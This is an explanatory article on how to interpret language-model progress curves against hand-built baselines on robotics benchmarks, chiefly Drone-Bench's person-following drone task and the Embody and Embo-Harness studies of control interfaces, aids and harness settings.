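# Reading progress curves of language models on robotics benchmarks: what it means when a new model passes a hand-built baseline

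## What these benchmarks test and what a hand-built baseline is

A robotics benchmark for language models is a fixed set of robot tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. The models tested are general-purpose ones such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which people mostly use to answer questions and write software. A harness, the software between the model and the robot, supplies the model's observations and tools and scores its output. Since 2025, several groups have tested successive models on the same tasks, producing a series of dated scores.

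A score of 70 out of 100 for driving down a corridor is hard to judge without knowing how well other methods do. Researchers therefore often build their own solution to the task, alone or with AI coding tools, and score it by the same rule. This solution is called a hand-built baseline, and a crossing is the first time any tested model scores at or above it on a task. Crossings began to appear in 2026, including several on Drone-Bench, the indoor drone test in Anthropic's *Project Pilot*. How much a crossing means depends on what the model controlled, how it controlled it, and how good the baseline was.

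### How engineers usually control a robot

A small wheeled robot in an office building might have to drive from its charging dock to the kitchen. Engineers normally divide this job among several components. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, arranges the components in a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting.

The robot has a camera, a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby surfaces, and counters that track wheel turns. Mapping software combines many readings from these sensors into a floor plan that marks walls and free space. Localization software then matches the current readings against the plan to estimate where the robot is and which way it faces. It must keep updating this estimate because wheels slip, so a position calculated from wheel turns alone becomes less accurate over time.

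The next step is planning, the search for a collision-free route from the dock to the kitchen. Many systems use two planners. The robot in *From Language to Navigation Goals* (2026) uses Nav2, a standard navigation package, in which a global planner computes the whole route and a local planner keeps adjusting the motion to nearby obstacles, such as a person who steps into the corridor. Finally, a controller converts the route into forward and turning speeds, and the motor electronics convert those speeds into wheel motion. *Category Theory for Autonomous Robots* (2023) describes one such deployment, in which a wheeled robot with a separate route planner, position estimator and controller drove repeatedly through 16 waypoints at a university.

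The components run at the same time but at very different speeds, each using the latest output of the others. For a four-rotor drone, Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates of about 30 updates a second for object detection, 2 for the 3D map, 10 for the trajectory planner and 200 for the flight controller, which reads motion sensors that may report 1,000 times a second. Because the components depend on one another, a good planner will produce a bad route if the map is bad. Benchmark designers can test one component separately, as a sub-task, or test the integrated task, which is the whole physical job, where each component must use the real output of the ones before it.

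A newer approach combines much of the chain into one neural network. Roboticists use the word policy for any program or neural network that turns observations into robot actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network policy trained to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot motion. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a robot using such a system must still perceive, decide and move. Engineers also still use the older division. *EasyNav* (2026), a navigation architecture, separates sensing, environment representation, state estimation, planning and control.

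### Four ways for a language model to take part

A control interface is the means by which a model acts on a robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models through four of them. Most of this work used the physics engine MuJoCo as a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings would move. Simulators let researchers repeat a test many times without hardware. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test of household errands, used a real robot on the grounds that simulations do not reliably predict the messiness of the physical world.

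Under direct control, the model picks each command itself. It might receive a photograph from the office robot, order half a metre of forward motion, receive another photograph, and continue this way until the robot reaches the kitchen. On a legged robot, the commands may be the turning forces at the joints. Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling such a robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds, but the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds per command even without extended reasoning. The researchers therefore froze the simulator while the model computed its next command. They present the resulting scores as an approximate upper bound, since a real robot would keep moving and could fall while it waited.

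A model can write a controller instead of choosing commands itself. A controller is a program that takes in observations and puts out actions, and it runs without the model. Ordinary code runs fast enough to control the joints. But when writing the code, the model must anticipate whatever the robot will encounter, although many tests let it revise the program after a failed attempt. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models, identifies the main difficulty as the gap between code, which is discrete and symbolic, and physical motion, which is continuous, partly random and sensitive to calibration and contact.

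Reinforcement learning adds a step, in which the model sets up the training of a separate policy that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In Berman and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote the reward function, designed the network (up to 200,000 parameters) and set the training schedule, with four hours for each legged-robot session. For the office robot, a sensible reward would increase with every metre gained towards the kitchen and decrease with each collision. If the reward depended only on wheel speed, the robot could learn to drive fast in circles instead of heading for the kitchen.

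The model can also direct a policy that already exists. Berman and colleagues gave models a four-legged robot with a pretrained walking policy. The model only had to send forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the policy moved the legs. With a robot arm, a VLA proposed each movement and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. Sharrock and colleagues cite Figure and Google DeepMind as companies whose robots similarly combine a language model for planning and reasoning with a VLA for the movements. On the office robot, the existing policy could be the navigation package, and the model may only have to work out where the kitchen is.

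### History: planners and code writers, 2022

Two systems from Google's robotics researchers set the pattern for much of this. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, April 2022) presented SayCan, which used a language model to plan with a fixed set of trained skills, such as "find a sponge". The language model rated how likely each skill was to be a useful next step, a second network estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's present situation, and the system ran the skill with the highest product of the two probabilities. Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct and 74% of the executions successful; in a real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, September 2022) had a language model write the robot's program instead, and compared the programs in simulation with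 CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On familiar multi-step tasks, the programs succeeded in 97.2% of trials and CLIPort in 78.8%. CLIPort did better on familiar tasks that required precise spatial arrangement, with 97.3% against 89.3%. With unfamiliar instructions and objects, CLIPort almost always failed, while the programs still succeeded in 80% of multi-step and 62% of spatial trials. The programs could only call perception and movement functions that people had supplied, so the model's contribution to these results was the logic that joined those functions together. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of later work in this line, treats code in general as the control interface between a model and its environment.

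### What a score can be set against

A hand-built baseline is one reference among several that researchers use, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Reference | What a score at or above it can show |
|---|---|
| Random or idle play | The model's commands achieve more than chance or inaction |
| Absolute engineering threshold | The robot meets a stated physical requirement |
| Novices | The model does as well as people new to robots on the same job |
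| An expert's program | The model matches the engineering that one specialist put into the task |
| A human-AI team's program | The model alone matches what people achieve with current coding tools |
| A trained policy | The model matches a network that learned from robot data or practice |
| A human operator | The model controls the robot as well as a person at the controls |

Only the two kinds of program in the table are hand-built baselines in the sense defined above. Idle play is a low bar, but it is useful for robots that are hard to control. Berman and colleagues showed that a simulated humanoid collapsed when it received no commands, so even balancing briefly is an improvement. They also used a fixed threshold, requiring a robot dog to find a table marked with a blue X and stop within a metre of it. Someone had to choose that distance, but it stays the same whoever attempts the task.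 For manipulation, they compared against a trained policy, the VLA MolmoAct working on its own.

Butter-Bench is the clearest case of a comparison with human operators. Sharrock and colleagues had three people drive the same wheeled robot through a web interface, with the same tools as the models and no prior knowledge of the tasks or the layout. On average, the people completed 95% of the tasks and the best model completed 40%.

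That comparison is easy to confuse with the one in Project Pilot, where the reference is software. Andon Labs, the company that built Drone-Bench, wrote an algorithm for each sub-task with the help of coding agents. Anthropic describes the result as what AI experts who are not full-time roboticists can do with modern tools. Unaided people could do worse, and a determined human-AI effort could do better. Anthropic sometimes calls this reference "the human baseline", but a program flies the drone, so passing it shows little about how a model would compare with a skilled pilot.

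### How to draw a frontier curve

With a baseline fixed, researchers can plot progress towards it. The usual picture is a frontier curve, which gives the best score that any model had reached by each date. If model *i* came out on date *tᵢ* and its best run scored *sᵢ*, the height of the curve at date *t* is

F(t) = max { sᵢ : tᵢ ≤ t }

and the crossing falls on the first date at which F(t) is at least *b*, the baseline's score. The scores below are invented. The task is the drive to the kitchen, and an engineer's program scored 70.

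| Model | Released | Best run | Frontier | Frontier as share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2025 | 20 | 20 | 29% |
| B | August 2025 | 45 | 45 | 64% |
| C | November 2025 | 38 | 45 | 64% |
| D | February 2026 | 72 | 72 | 103% (crossing) |
| E | June 2026 | 66 | 72 | 103% |

On a chart this makes a staircase with steps in March 2025, August 2025 and February 2026. Model D crosses the baseline. A score of exactly 70 would also have counted, because the rule in Project Pilot, like the definition here, includes a model that meets the baseline. Models C and E add no steps because neither beat the best earlier score. The curve never falls because it plots the best score so far, so a flat stretch can hide a newer model that did worse than an older one, as E did.

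A frontier curve of best runs can also hide a newer model with a better average. Suppose each model had three attempts, and that D scored 72, 52 and 41 while E scored 66, 64 and 62. D's best run, the highest of its attempts, is 72, and its average run, their mean, is 55. E's best run is 66 and its average run is 64. A frontier curve of average runs would climb to 64 in June 2026, when the best-run curve stays flat. It would still be six points below the baseline four months after the best-run curve crossed it.

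## Drone-Bench: four of five baselines passed, and a failed flight

Drone-Bench has a progress curve of this kind, with a gap between best and average runs. Andon Labs built the benchmark and tested 15 models on it for Project Pilot, which it published with Anthropic in July 2026. By then the best model had passed the baseline on four of the five sub-tasks, but its code failed to fly a real drone from one room to the next.

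### The task and its five parts

The drone is a small, off-the-shelf quadcopter. It has to find a particular person in an office, follow them, and find them again if they leave the camera's view. Its flight software uses a photograph of the person's face and videos of the office.

Anthropic's earlier experiment, Project Fetch, tested models on getting a robot dog to retrieve a beach ball, which was neither very useful nor very worrying. The ability to follow a person is useful because a rescue team could use it after a disaster, and worrying because an authority that oversteps its powers or an unaccountable private individual could use it too.

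Andon Labs divided the job into five sub-tasks.

| Sub-task | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Videos of the office | A 3D model, and a function that slices it into a flat map of obstacles |
| Localize | Office video frames with known camera poses, and the drone's current view | The drone's position on the obstacle map |
| Navigate | The obstacle map, and position estimates from Localize | A path between rooms, and the flight along it |
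| Detect | A photograph of the person's face, and the drone's video | A bounding box around the person in each frame |
| Follow | The bounding boxes | Movements that keep the person centred and at a steady distance |

A pose is a position plus the direction the camera points, and a bounding box is a rectangle around something in an image.

Reconstruct, Localize and Navigate all concern the building. In Navigate, the controls are noisy, meaning that the drone does not move exactly as commanded, so the program keeps calling Localize during the flight to correct its course. Detect and Follow work from the camera picture, so they need no map.

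The models write the programs that fly the drone. Engineers already have algorithms for all of these sub-tasks. According to Anthropic, the hard part for a model is to understand the problem, find existing software that solves it, adapt that software to this drone and this office, and make everything run in real time. A high score is therefore evidence of engineering skill and does not require a new method.

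Andon Labs reproduced each sub-task in software, whereas Project Fetch had been entirely physical. A simulation is easy to repeat, and it also contains the right answers. For example, when a model estimates the angle of the simulated camera, the testers can look up the true angle and compute the error.

Another benchmark with almost the same name, *drone bench*, covers simpler methods of drone control, such as PID control, a standard technique that continually corrects a machine's motion based on its measured error. Its results are separate from those described here.

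### The reference and the people behind it

Andon Labs used coding agents for the reference algorithms because, according to Anthropic, programmers who work without AI tools are becoming less typical of the profession. Combined, the five algorithms flew the whole mission. A published recording shows the drone avoiding obstacles, with a green rectangle drawn around the person it has found. The mission was therefore possible with that drone in that office, so the hardware alone cannot explain a model's failure.

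Anthropic infers that a model that passes all five baselines can do this surveillance job at least as well as Andon Labs' team did. This assumes that five programs that work separately will also work when joined.

Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, one of the team's two founders, studied AI at ETH Zürich and spent time at Google and Disney Research, and that the other, Axel Backlund, was a data engineer at McKinsey's AI arm. These backgrounds fit Anthropic's description of its "human baseline" as the work of AI experts.

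Andon Labs ran all the evaluations, and Anthropic had no access to the benchmark. A developer with access to the tasks could train a model on them, even by accident, and the scores would then overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. Anthropic did advise on the design of Drone-Bench, however, and according to Observer, Andon Labs' first real-world test was an AI-operated vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Andon Labs describes Drone-Bench as independent but based on Project Pilot.

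Andon Labs also has an interest in striking demonstrations, since its declared purpose is to show people what AI can do. Some critics doubt that this purpose is as noble as the company claims, according to 世界新聞網's *危險無人機*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by SFGATE, a San Francisco news site. Petersson replies that Andon Labs makes no autonomous weapons, has no contract with the US defence department, and tests AI in plainly harmful areas so that the public and policymakers can make informed decisions. This dispute over motive doesn't change the scores, but it is a reason to give more weight to the repeated simulations than to any single video.

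### The scores in July 2026

The 15 models came from three developers.

| Developer | Models tested |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, a November version of GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, long before Drone-Bench existed, so much of the curve comes from Andon Labs running old models on a new test. The crossing dates depend on which models it tested. Only two are from Google, and if an untested model would have passed a baseline earlier, the curve dates that crossing too late.

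Newer models did better on all the sub-tasks. They did best on Detect and Follow, and worst on Reconstruct and Localize. With Claude Fable 5, the best model scores passed the baseline on every sub-task except Reconstruct, where the top score was about 47% of the reference.

That 47% is a share of the reference algorithm's score, not the share of the office that the model mapped. The harm from the shortfall depends on where the errors are. A drone might still get through a door using a map with every wall slightly out of place, but one false opening in an otherwise accurate map could send it into a wall. Anthropic's chart shows the frontier near 100% of the baseline on the other four sub-tasks, so it is hard to tell how far past the baseline Fable 5 went.

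These results also come from the best of ten simulations. Models reached the baseline at least once on four of the five sub-tasks, but Fable 5's average run reached it on only three. Anthropic does not say which of the four the average run missed. Localize seems most likely, since models found it hard and Detect and Follow easy, but Navigate is possible too.

Anthropic estimates that average performance trails best performance by about six months. Fable 5's average in mid-2026 roughly matched the best single runs of earlier models at the start of the year. The average matters more to anyone who wants to use the drone, because they cannot fly ten times and keep only the best flight.

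Reliability also matters to Anthropic beyond drones because it affects whether people stay in charge of models. While models are weak, keeping a person in charge is an easy decision because it saves time and prevents expensive mistakes. Once models reliably match a reasonable human effort, companies and governments will be tempted to see that person as a cost. Something similar has already happened with coding agents. People at first approved nearly every action, but within months they trusted the agents to do long tasks with little intervention.

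### How Fable 5 prepared its programs

People who read Fable 5's submissions noticed that the model tended to run its own analysis before submitting a program. In one submission, it worked out the tilt of the drone's camera. A camera that points slightly downwards shows everything higher in the picture than a level camera would, so a program that ignores the tilt will misjudge where things are.

Fable 5 estimated the camera's tilt from a video of a simulated corridor. It separated the floor from the rest of the picture, detected edges, and picked out the straight lines of grout between the tiles. Parallel lines on a floor appear to meet in the distance at the vanishing point. When the camera is level, this point lies halfway up the image. If the camera points downwards, the point moves up, and how far it moves gives the tilt. The estimate was within four degrees of the true value.

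Whether four degrees is good depends on the use. Suppose that a program judged distances along the floor from this angle, with the camera 1.5 metres up. A spot on the floor 5 metres away lies about 17 degrees below the horizontal. If the tilt were wrong by the full four degrees, the program would place the spot at either 4 metres or 6.7 metres. This would probably do for telling the near end of a corridor from the far end, but it would be a poor way to find the edge of a doorway. (The camera height and distance are invented, and Fable 5's program may have used the angle quite differently.)

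In another run, the model built a rough two-dimensional, top-down simulation of the Follow environment and tested its program there before using a submission. The simulation differed from the real test environment but was close enough to expose some easy bugs.

Both episodes show ordinary good engineering. They suggest that Drone-Bench measures the ability to adapt known methods, since vanishing points are textbook geometry and the model contributed the idea of using them. They are much weaker evidence of how often Fable 5 works like this. Anthropic calls it a trend but gives examples without a count, and does not report whether submissions with such checks scored higher than those without.

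### The flight

The real drone then attempted the whole mission with Fable 5's programs. It found and followed the person noticeably better than with the reference algorithms, and in a side-by-side recording it stays closer to the person with Fable 5's program than with Andon Labs' own.

However, it could not get from room to room. Errors in the reconstruction led to errors in localization and navigation, and the drone flew into a wall where its software had placed a doorway.

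The program failed at the parts of the task that depend on the map and succeeded at those that need only the camera picture. Navigation failed even though Fable 5 had passed the baseline on Navigate in simulation. The most likely explanation is that the separate Navigate test supplied a good map, whereas in the office the program had to use the map from Fable 5's own reconstruction. Reconstruct was therefore the bottleneck sub-task, the one whose failure prevents the integrated task even when the others succeed.

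Anthropic concludes that reconstruction is the only part still missing, and that the whole mission will suddenly become possible once a model can do it. It presents this as an advantage of testing the parts separately, because the five curves show the progress made before the first successful flight. Someone who watched only complete flights would see model after model fail until one succeeded, and would take that success for a sudden leap.

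This is a reasonable reading, but the flight does not establish it, because a bad map can hide other faults. If the drone never gets through the first doorway, nobody learns whether its localization would have held up in the second room with a good map, under real light and motor noise. Anthropic also does not report the number of flights, so the better following is an observation from a demonstration, without a success rate.

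### Models released after July

On 21 September, Bloj (2026) reported in *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had become the first to pass Drone-Bench, with better results than the reference on all five sub-tasks. If the report is right, a model passed the last of the five baselines about two months after Project Pilot appeared. Bloj describes the reference as a human operator assisted by AI, but it is still a set of programs.

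世界新聞網 reports, slightly more cautiously, that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored above 90%, almost as good as the code written by people. That is hard to reconcile with "better on all five", but both could be true if one refers to average runs and the other to best runs, or if the 90% is some other kind of overall score.

It is worth working out how much an overall score above 90% would show. Suppose that it is the plain average of the five sub-tasks, each expressed as a share of the baseline and capped at 100%. The July frontier, with 100% on four sub-tasks and 47% on Reconstruct, would already have had an overall score of

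(4 × 100 + 47) / 5 = 89.4

If the 90% is an average over the five sub-tasks, a model with full marks on the other four would need only a little over 50% on Reconstruct to exceed it. Fable 5.1 could then have scored above 90% with a map hardly better than the one that led the drone into a wall. If the 90% instead applies to each sub-task separately, the Reconstruct score would have almost doubled within a couple of months. The published percentage is compatible with both readings, which have very different consequences for a real flight. For Astra, Bloj separately stated that it passed all five baselines.

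世界新聞網 describes a new video post that begins with a prompt asking ChatGPT to find a person and follow him. The footage then shows a drone's view as it identifies the man, follows him between rooms and fires a small mock munition at him. If a model's programs flew the drone throughout, they completed the part of the mission that Fable 5's programs had failed. But Andon Labs ran the drone with its own code as well as with code from language models, and 世界新聞網 does not specify which produced the footage. The reference algorithms had already flown the whole mission by July, so a video of a successful flight is evidence about a model only if we know that the model's code flew the drone.

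Petersson's team wants to show what people with little programming experience can do with AI models. A model that passes all five baselines is a step toward that because it replaces the experts' algorithms, but the experts' other work is still needed. Andon Labs chose the drone, filmed the office, divided the mission into five parts and built the simulations where a model could test its programs. A novice with only a prompt would have to do without this work or get the model to do it, and the five scores do not measure whether the model could.

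### Limits, and an objection to mapping first

Anthropic acknowledges that the drones flew slowly, in a single office floor plan with a limited number of people, and that nobody tested them outdoors in a large crowd. It regards the results as a real signal of where models are heading, but says that assessing operational capability would take more varied and realistic experiments.

Despite these limits, the comparison between the models and the reference is fair for this office, because both were tested in it. It is much less clear that either would work in a building with glass walls, or around a person who runs. Their ranking might even change, because a program that suits one floor plan very well can do badly in another, and a test with only one floor plan can't show this.

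When Andon Labs announced the benchmark, one commenter objected that its fixed sequence of five parts was too structured. A person who has to walk into a room and follow someone starts looking right away, avoids obstacles as they come up, and learns the layout along the way rather than surveying the whole room first.

Andon Labs replied that the alternative is to let the model choose each movement, such as flying three metres forward or turning 25 degrees. It had found that this makes the drone far too slow to follow anyone, and that models are very bad at it.

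The reply is convincing about direct control, and it is consistent with the delays of several seconds per command that Berman and colleagues measured on other robots. But it doesn't fully address the objection, because the commenter complained about making the map first and Andon Labs answered a question about who issues the commands. A program can also explore an unmapped space. Roboticists have long used software that builds a map as the robot moves while tracking the robot's position on it, and a model could write or adapt such a program that runs at full speed.

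Anthropic describes all five sub-tasks as necessary for the mission. But if a drone can find its way without a complete map made in advance, Reconstruct is necessary only for this design, and a model that scored 47% on it might still have completed the mission another way. Because of Andon Labs' design, the July result would then understate how close Fable 5 was to a working surveillance drone. On the other hand, the fixed sequence may have helped the models, since they didn't have to decide how to divide up the problem. Testing this would take a version of the benchmark in which the model gets the drone and the goal and chooses the method.

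## Check what the model was given to control the robot with

On Drone-Bench, the models wrote the programs that flew the drone. Andon Labs had also let models choose each movement themselves, and found them slow and very bad at it. The same models would probably have scored much lower on Drone-Bench if they had controlled the drone that way.

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models and found that they did well on high-level tasks, but the best of them, GPT-4o, averaged only 28.9% on low-level manipulation. Embody, the benchmark suite that Berman and colleagues described in July 2026, allows a closer comparison because it connects the same models to the same robots in several ways.

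### What Embody tests

| Robot | Tasks | What the model provides |
|---|---|---|
| Three simple simulated machines: a pendulum, a one-legged hopper and TwinFlipper, a pinball game | Balance the pendulum, hop forwards, keep the ball in the air | Direct commands, a program, or a policy it trains |
| Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 powered joints | Stand up, balance, walk | Direct commands, a program, or a policy it trains (for walking, only a program) |
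| The Go2 with a pretrained walking policy | Eleven navigation tasks | Forward, sideways and turning speeds |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints | Stand up, balance | Direct commands, a program, or a policy it trains |
| Franka Panda, a fixed arm with seven joints | 40 kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on a stove | Hand movements, or decisions about movements that a VLA proposes |

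Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five companies. Six were Claude models, from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, and the others included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers used one prompt template for each interface and did not tune it for individual models. They did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so the results are for an earlier generation of models.

Most combinations of a model and a setting got 35 trials. The navigation suite got 100 and the kitchen tasks 200, with five random starting arrangements for each of the 40 tasks. Small differences on the 35-trial tests mean little, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would score more than 8 percentage points above or below that about a third of the time.

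The headline result is a composite score, which averages the results after putting them on a common scale. Opus 4 had the lowest composite, 0.115, and Mythos Preview the highest, 0.389. The average combines balancing times, air times and success rates, so 0.389 doesn't mean that Mythos Preview completed 39% of the tasks. The composite also leaves out the navigation suite, although a robot in actual use would have help like the ready-made walking policy which that suite provides.

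An average over interfaces can also hide differences that matter to a user. Suppose one model scores 0.6 when it writes programs and 0.1 when it commands the joints, and another scores 0.35 both ways. Their averages are equal, but the first is much more useful to someone whose robot accepts programs.

### The same models through different interfaces

The pendulum and the hopper are standard exercises in reinforcement learning, so models have probably met many solutions in their training text. Berman and colleagues therefore invented TwinFlipper, which no model had seen. The model controls the flippers, and its score depends on how much time the ball spends above a set height without touching anything. Hitting the ball as hard as possible gets some air time, but controlled bounces get much more.

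Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did better than Opus 4 and 4.1 on almost all the tests with simple machines. On TwinFlipper, however, every model did badly when it had to choose the flipper commands step by step. Nearly all models also did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a program, because training involves designing a reward and an environment and waiting longer for each result. GPT-5.4 was an exception. It was relatively weak through the other interfaces but was the only model to consistently train a competent TwinFlipper policy, so a benchmark that tested only trained policies on this game would have ranked it first.

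The interface made a similar difference on the four-legged robot. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote programs that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues consider long enough to show stable balance. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote programs that were about as good, but fell far behind when they controlled the motors directly. Opus 4.6 could keep the robot balanced with direct control but couldn't make it stand up.

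These successes were fragile. The researchers reset the robot between attempts, and only a few models balanced it robustly on the first try. When the researchers allowed the robot to start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it upright.

The humanoid was harder still, and no model ever made it stand up from the floor. Models improved between Opus 4 and Opus 4.7 at balancing a humanoid that was already upright, but a progress curve for standing up alone would be flat at zero.

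To control the arm, the model sent seven numbers at a time to move and turn the hand and work the gripper. After each movement it received pictures and force readings, but never the objects' coordinates. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with the best model, Mythos Preview, completing 11 of its 200 trials.

The models differed much more clearly in partial progress. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 or 4.1 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. But more grasping does not always mean more finished tasks. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but completed more tasks, because Opus 4.6 made more mistakes and had to correct them. When a VLA proposed the movements, every model did far better than it had alone.

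In the navigation tasks, the model didn't have to control the robot's legs, so the tasks tested whether it could find its way. It received images from a forward-facing camera and had to search an arena for a red sphere, get through a maze, or return to its starting point after the markers along the route had vanished. In one task, the researchers secretly distorted the model's commands to test whether it would detect the robot drifting off course.

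On a scale from 0 to 100 over all eleven tasks, Mythos Preview scored 54 and Opus 4.6 about 40. Scores rose clearly between Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and again between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but were roughly flat in between. During that flat period, some individual scores rose and others fell. Opus 4.7 gained 24 points over Opus 4.6 on noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, while its score for getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%. Berman and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was keeping track of the robot's position, which a walking policy does not solve.

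### What a paused simulator can show

Berman and colleagues paused the simulator between commands for both the simple machines and the legged robots. Without extended reasoning, the models gave 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second. A legged robot needs about 83, so the models were roughly 200 to 400 times too slow.

Two seconds of balancing takes about 166 commands, or 7 to 14 minutes of computation at those rates. With high reasoning, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn, so computing the same commands would take between 40 minutes and almost three hours.

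Without the pause, every model would fail because it responds too slowly, and the test could not distinguish a model that chooses sensible commands from one that doesn't. A score obtained with the pause can measure how well a model controls the robot when it has as much time as it needs, but not whether it would keep a real robot from falling.

It is also only an approximate guide to what a faster model would do. A frozen robot stays where the model last saw it, but a real one keeps moving, so the model would have to predict where it will be. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested a mild version of this problem with GPT-6 Astra and a simulated arm. When Astra had to choose its next movement while the arm was still carrying out the last one, its success rate fell from 58.3% to 51.7%, a difference of only four trials out of 60. The average share of the task completed also fell,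 from 68.3% to 53.6%. The paper reports that Astra concentrated on the immediate movement and struggled to anticipate the arm's later position.

If a benchmark pauses while the model chooses each command, its progress curve also won't show gains in speed. A new model that chose the same commands as an old one a hundred times faster would get the same score, even though it would be much closer to controlling a real robot.

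The pause matters much less for a program, which runs at full speed once the model has written it. It also matters less for an arm fixed to a table, which can hold still without falling over. Berman and colleagues did not pause the simulator for the arm. But slow models are still unsuitable for tasks where something else is moving, such as catching a ball. In *Robot-Use Agents* (September 2026), Isola argued that models like Fable and Astra were weakening old doubts about spatial and physical understanding, but he still listed delay and reliability among the remaining problems.

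### Small aids with large effects

Berman and colleagues also varied the information the models received. The aid that helped most with the arm was a cursor, a small red X on the picture from the gripper's camera. The model could move it and look up which object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the kitchen tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 50 trials (6%) without the cursor and 16 of 50 (32%) with it. The improvement is too large to plausibly be luck, and the model was the same in both cases.

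For navigation, the best aid was a compass that gave the robot's heading in degrees as text, which raised the score of every configuration tested. A coloured overlay showing depth made little difference to the arm or navigation, and slightly hurt the stronger models in navigation. Labels marking the outlines of objects did little for the arm.

The depth overlay showed distances across the whole picture, but the model had to extract the ones it needed. The cursor and the compass each provided a specific measurement as a number. This suggests that the models often had a reasonable plan but lacked a precise measurement.

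Later work on grasping supports this explanation. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) examined individual actions by GPT-6 Astra on 12 manipulation benchmarks. Astra almost never went for the wrong object. Three in five grasping failures occurred as the gripper closed, typically because it was slightly off in depth or to one side. A distance reading could prevent this kind of error.

An aid can also help one model and harm another. When a camera behind and above the robot replaced the forward view, Mythos Preview gained 10.7 points in navigation and Opus 4.7 gained 5.8, but Opus 4.6 lost 3.6. In another test, the tested model received a second model's description of the scene in words instead of pictures. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. A benchmark based on descriptions would therefore have made progress between generations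 look smaller.

Whether to allow such aids depends on what the score is for. A compass is cheap and most robots could carry one. The simulated cursor gives a bigger advantage because the simulator supplies every object's identity and distance, which a real robot would have to estimate with its own sensors and software.

### More attempts and more reasoning

On the simple machines, most of the progress between Claude generations came from learning between attempts. Nearly all the models did about equally poorly on their first attempts, with Opus 4 and 4.1 very slightly ahead on TwinFlipper and the pendulum. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 improved much more after seeing what had gone wrong. Mythos Preview was partly an exception, since many of its first attempts at the pendulum were good.

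A curve of first attempts would therefore show little progress while a curve of best attempts rises. Both would be accurate, but the first would suit a job where a failure breaks the robot, and the second a job where an engineer can test and revise a program before anyone relies on it.

Practice also had limits. In one navigation task, the model had a map of an L-shaped hallway but no camera, and it had to write every command in advance. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, and Opus improved more gradually. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a trial, even after 20 practice runs. The models appear to have learned one sequence of movements without becoming good at planning.

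Models can also correct mistakes within an attempt if the interface lets them see the results of their actions. Du and colleagues found that 49.8% of Astra's successful episodes contained at least one failed action. If Astra had been forced to commit to all its movements at the start, it might have lost up to about half of those successes. (This is a rough upper estimate, because a failed action does not always ruin the task.)

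Extra reasoning helped less than extra attempts. It made little difference to most of Embody's results, and newer Claude models did worse with it on the simple machines, perhaps because they overcomplicated easy problems. But GPT-5.4 gained significantly from extra reasoning in the locomotion tests, the only model to do so. In the navigation suite, Mythos Preview scored 40.2 at its lowest adaptive reasoning setting and 54.1 at its highest.

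Wu and colleagues got mixed results when they gave the newer Astra more reasoning. Its success rate was 58.3% with medium reasoning, 51.7% with high and 65% with extra high. The drop from medium to high is only four trials out of 60, so it may be chance. But when they asked Astra to estimate positions, its median error fell steadily from 11.2 to 7 centimetres as reasoning increased. Reasoning may help with this weakness even where its effect on whole tasks is unclear.

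### When the harness makes the curve jump

Wu and colleagues show most clearly that a score can rise without a better model. They used GPT-6 Astra throughout and changed the harness one part at a time, testing on 20 tabletop tasks with three trials each.

| Change kept at each step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting harness | 43.3% |
| Shorter time for each movement | 58.3% |
| Extra-high reasoning | 65.0% |
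| Larger camera pictures | 83.3% |
| Several actions allowed in one reply | 90.0% |

The first change shows how arbitrary some of these settings can be. Astra named a target, and the harness divided the movement towards it into a fixed number of steps. Astra tended to choose similar targets whatever that number was. Eight steps per movement worked best. With four, the arm often stopped before reaching the target. With 30, it moved so slowly that it often ran out of time, and the success rate fell to 21.7%.

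If a company had tested an old model with the starting harness and Astra with the final one, all the improvement in the table would have looked like progress between models. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because the researchers picked the best settings on the same 20 tasks they used to measure the improvement. A final version that also let Astra refine movements proposed by a VLA succeeded in 96.7% of trials on those tasks and 83.3% on the full set of 120. The success rate may have been higher on the 20 tasks because they were easier, because some of the settings happened to suit them, or both.

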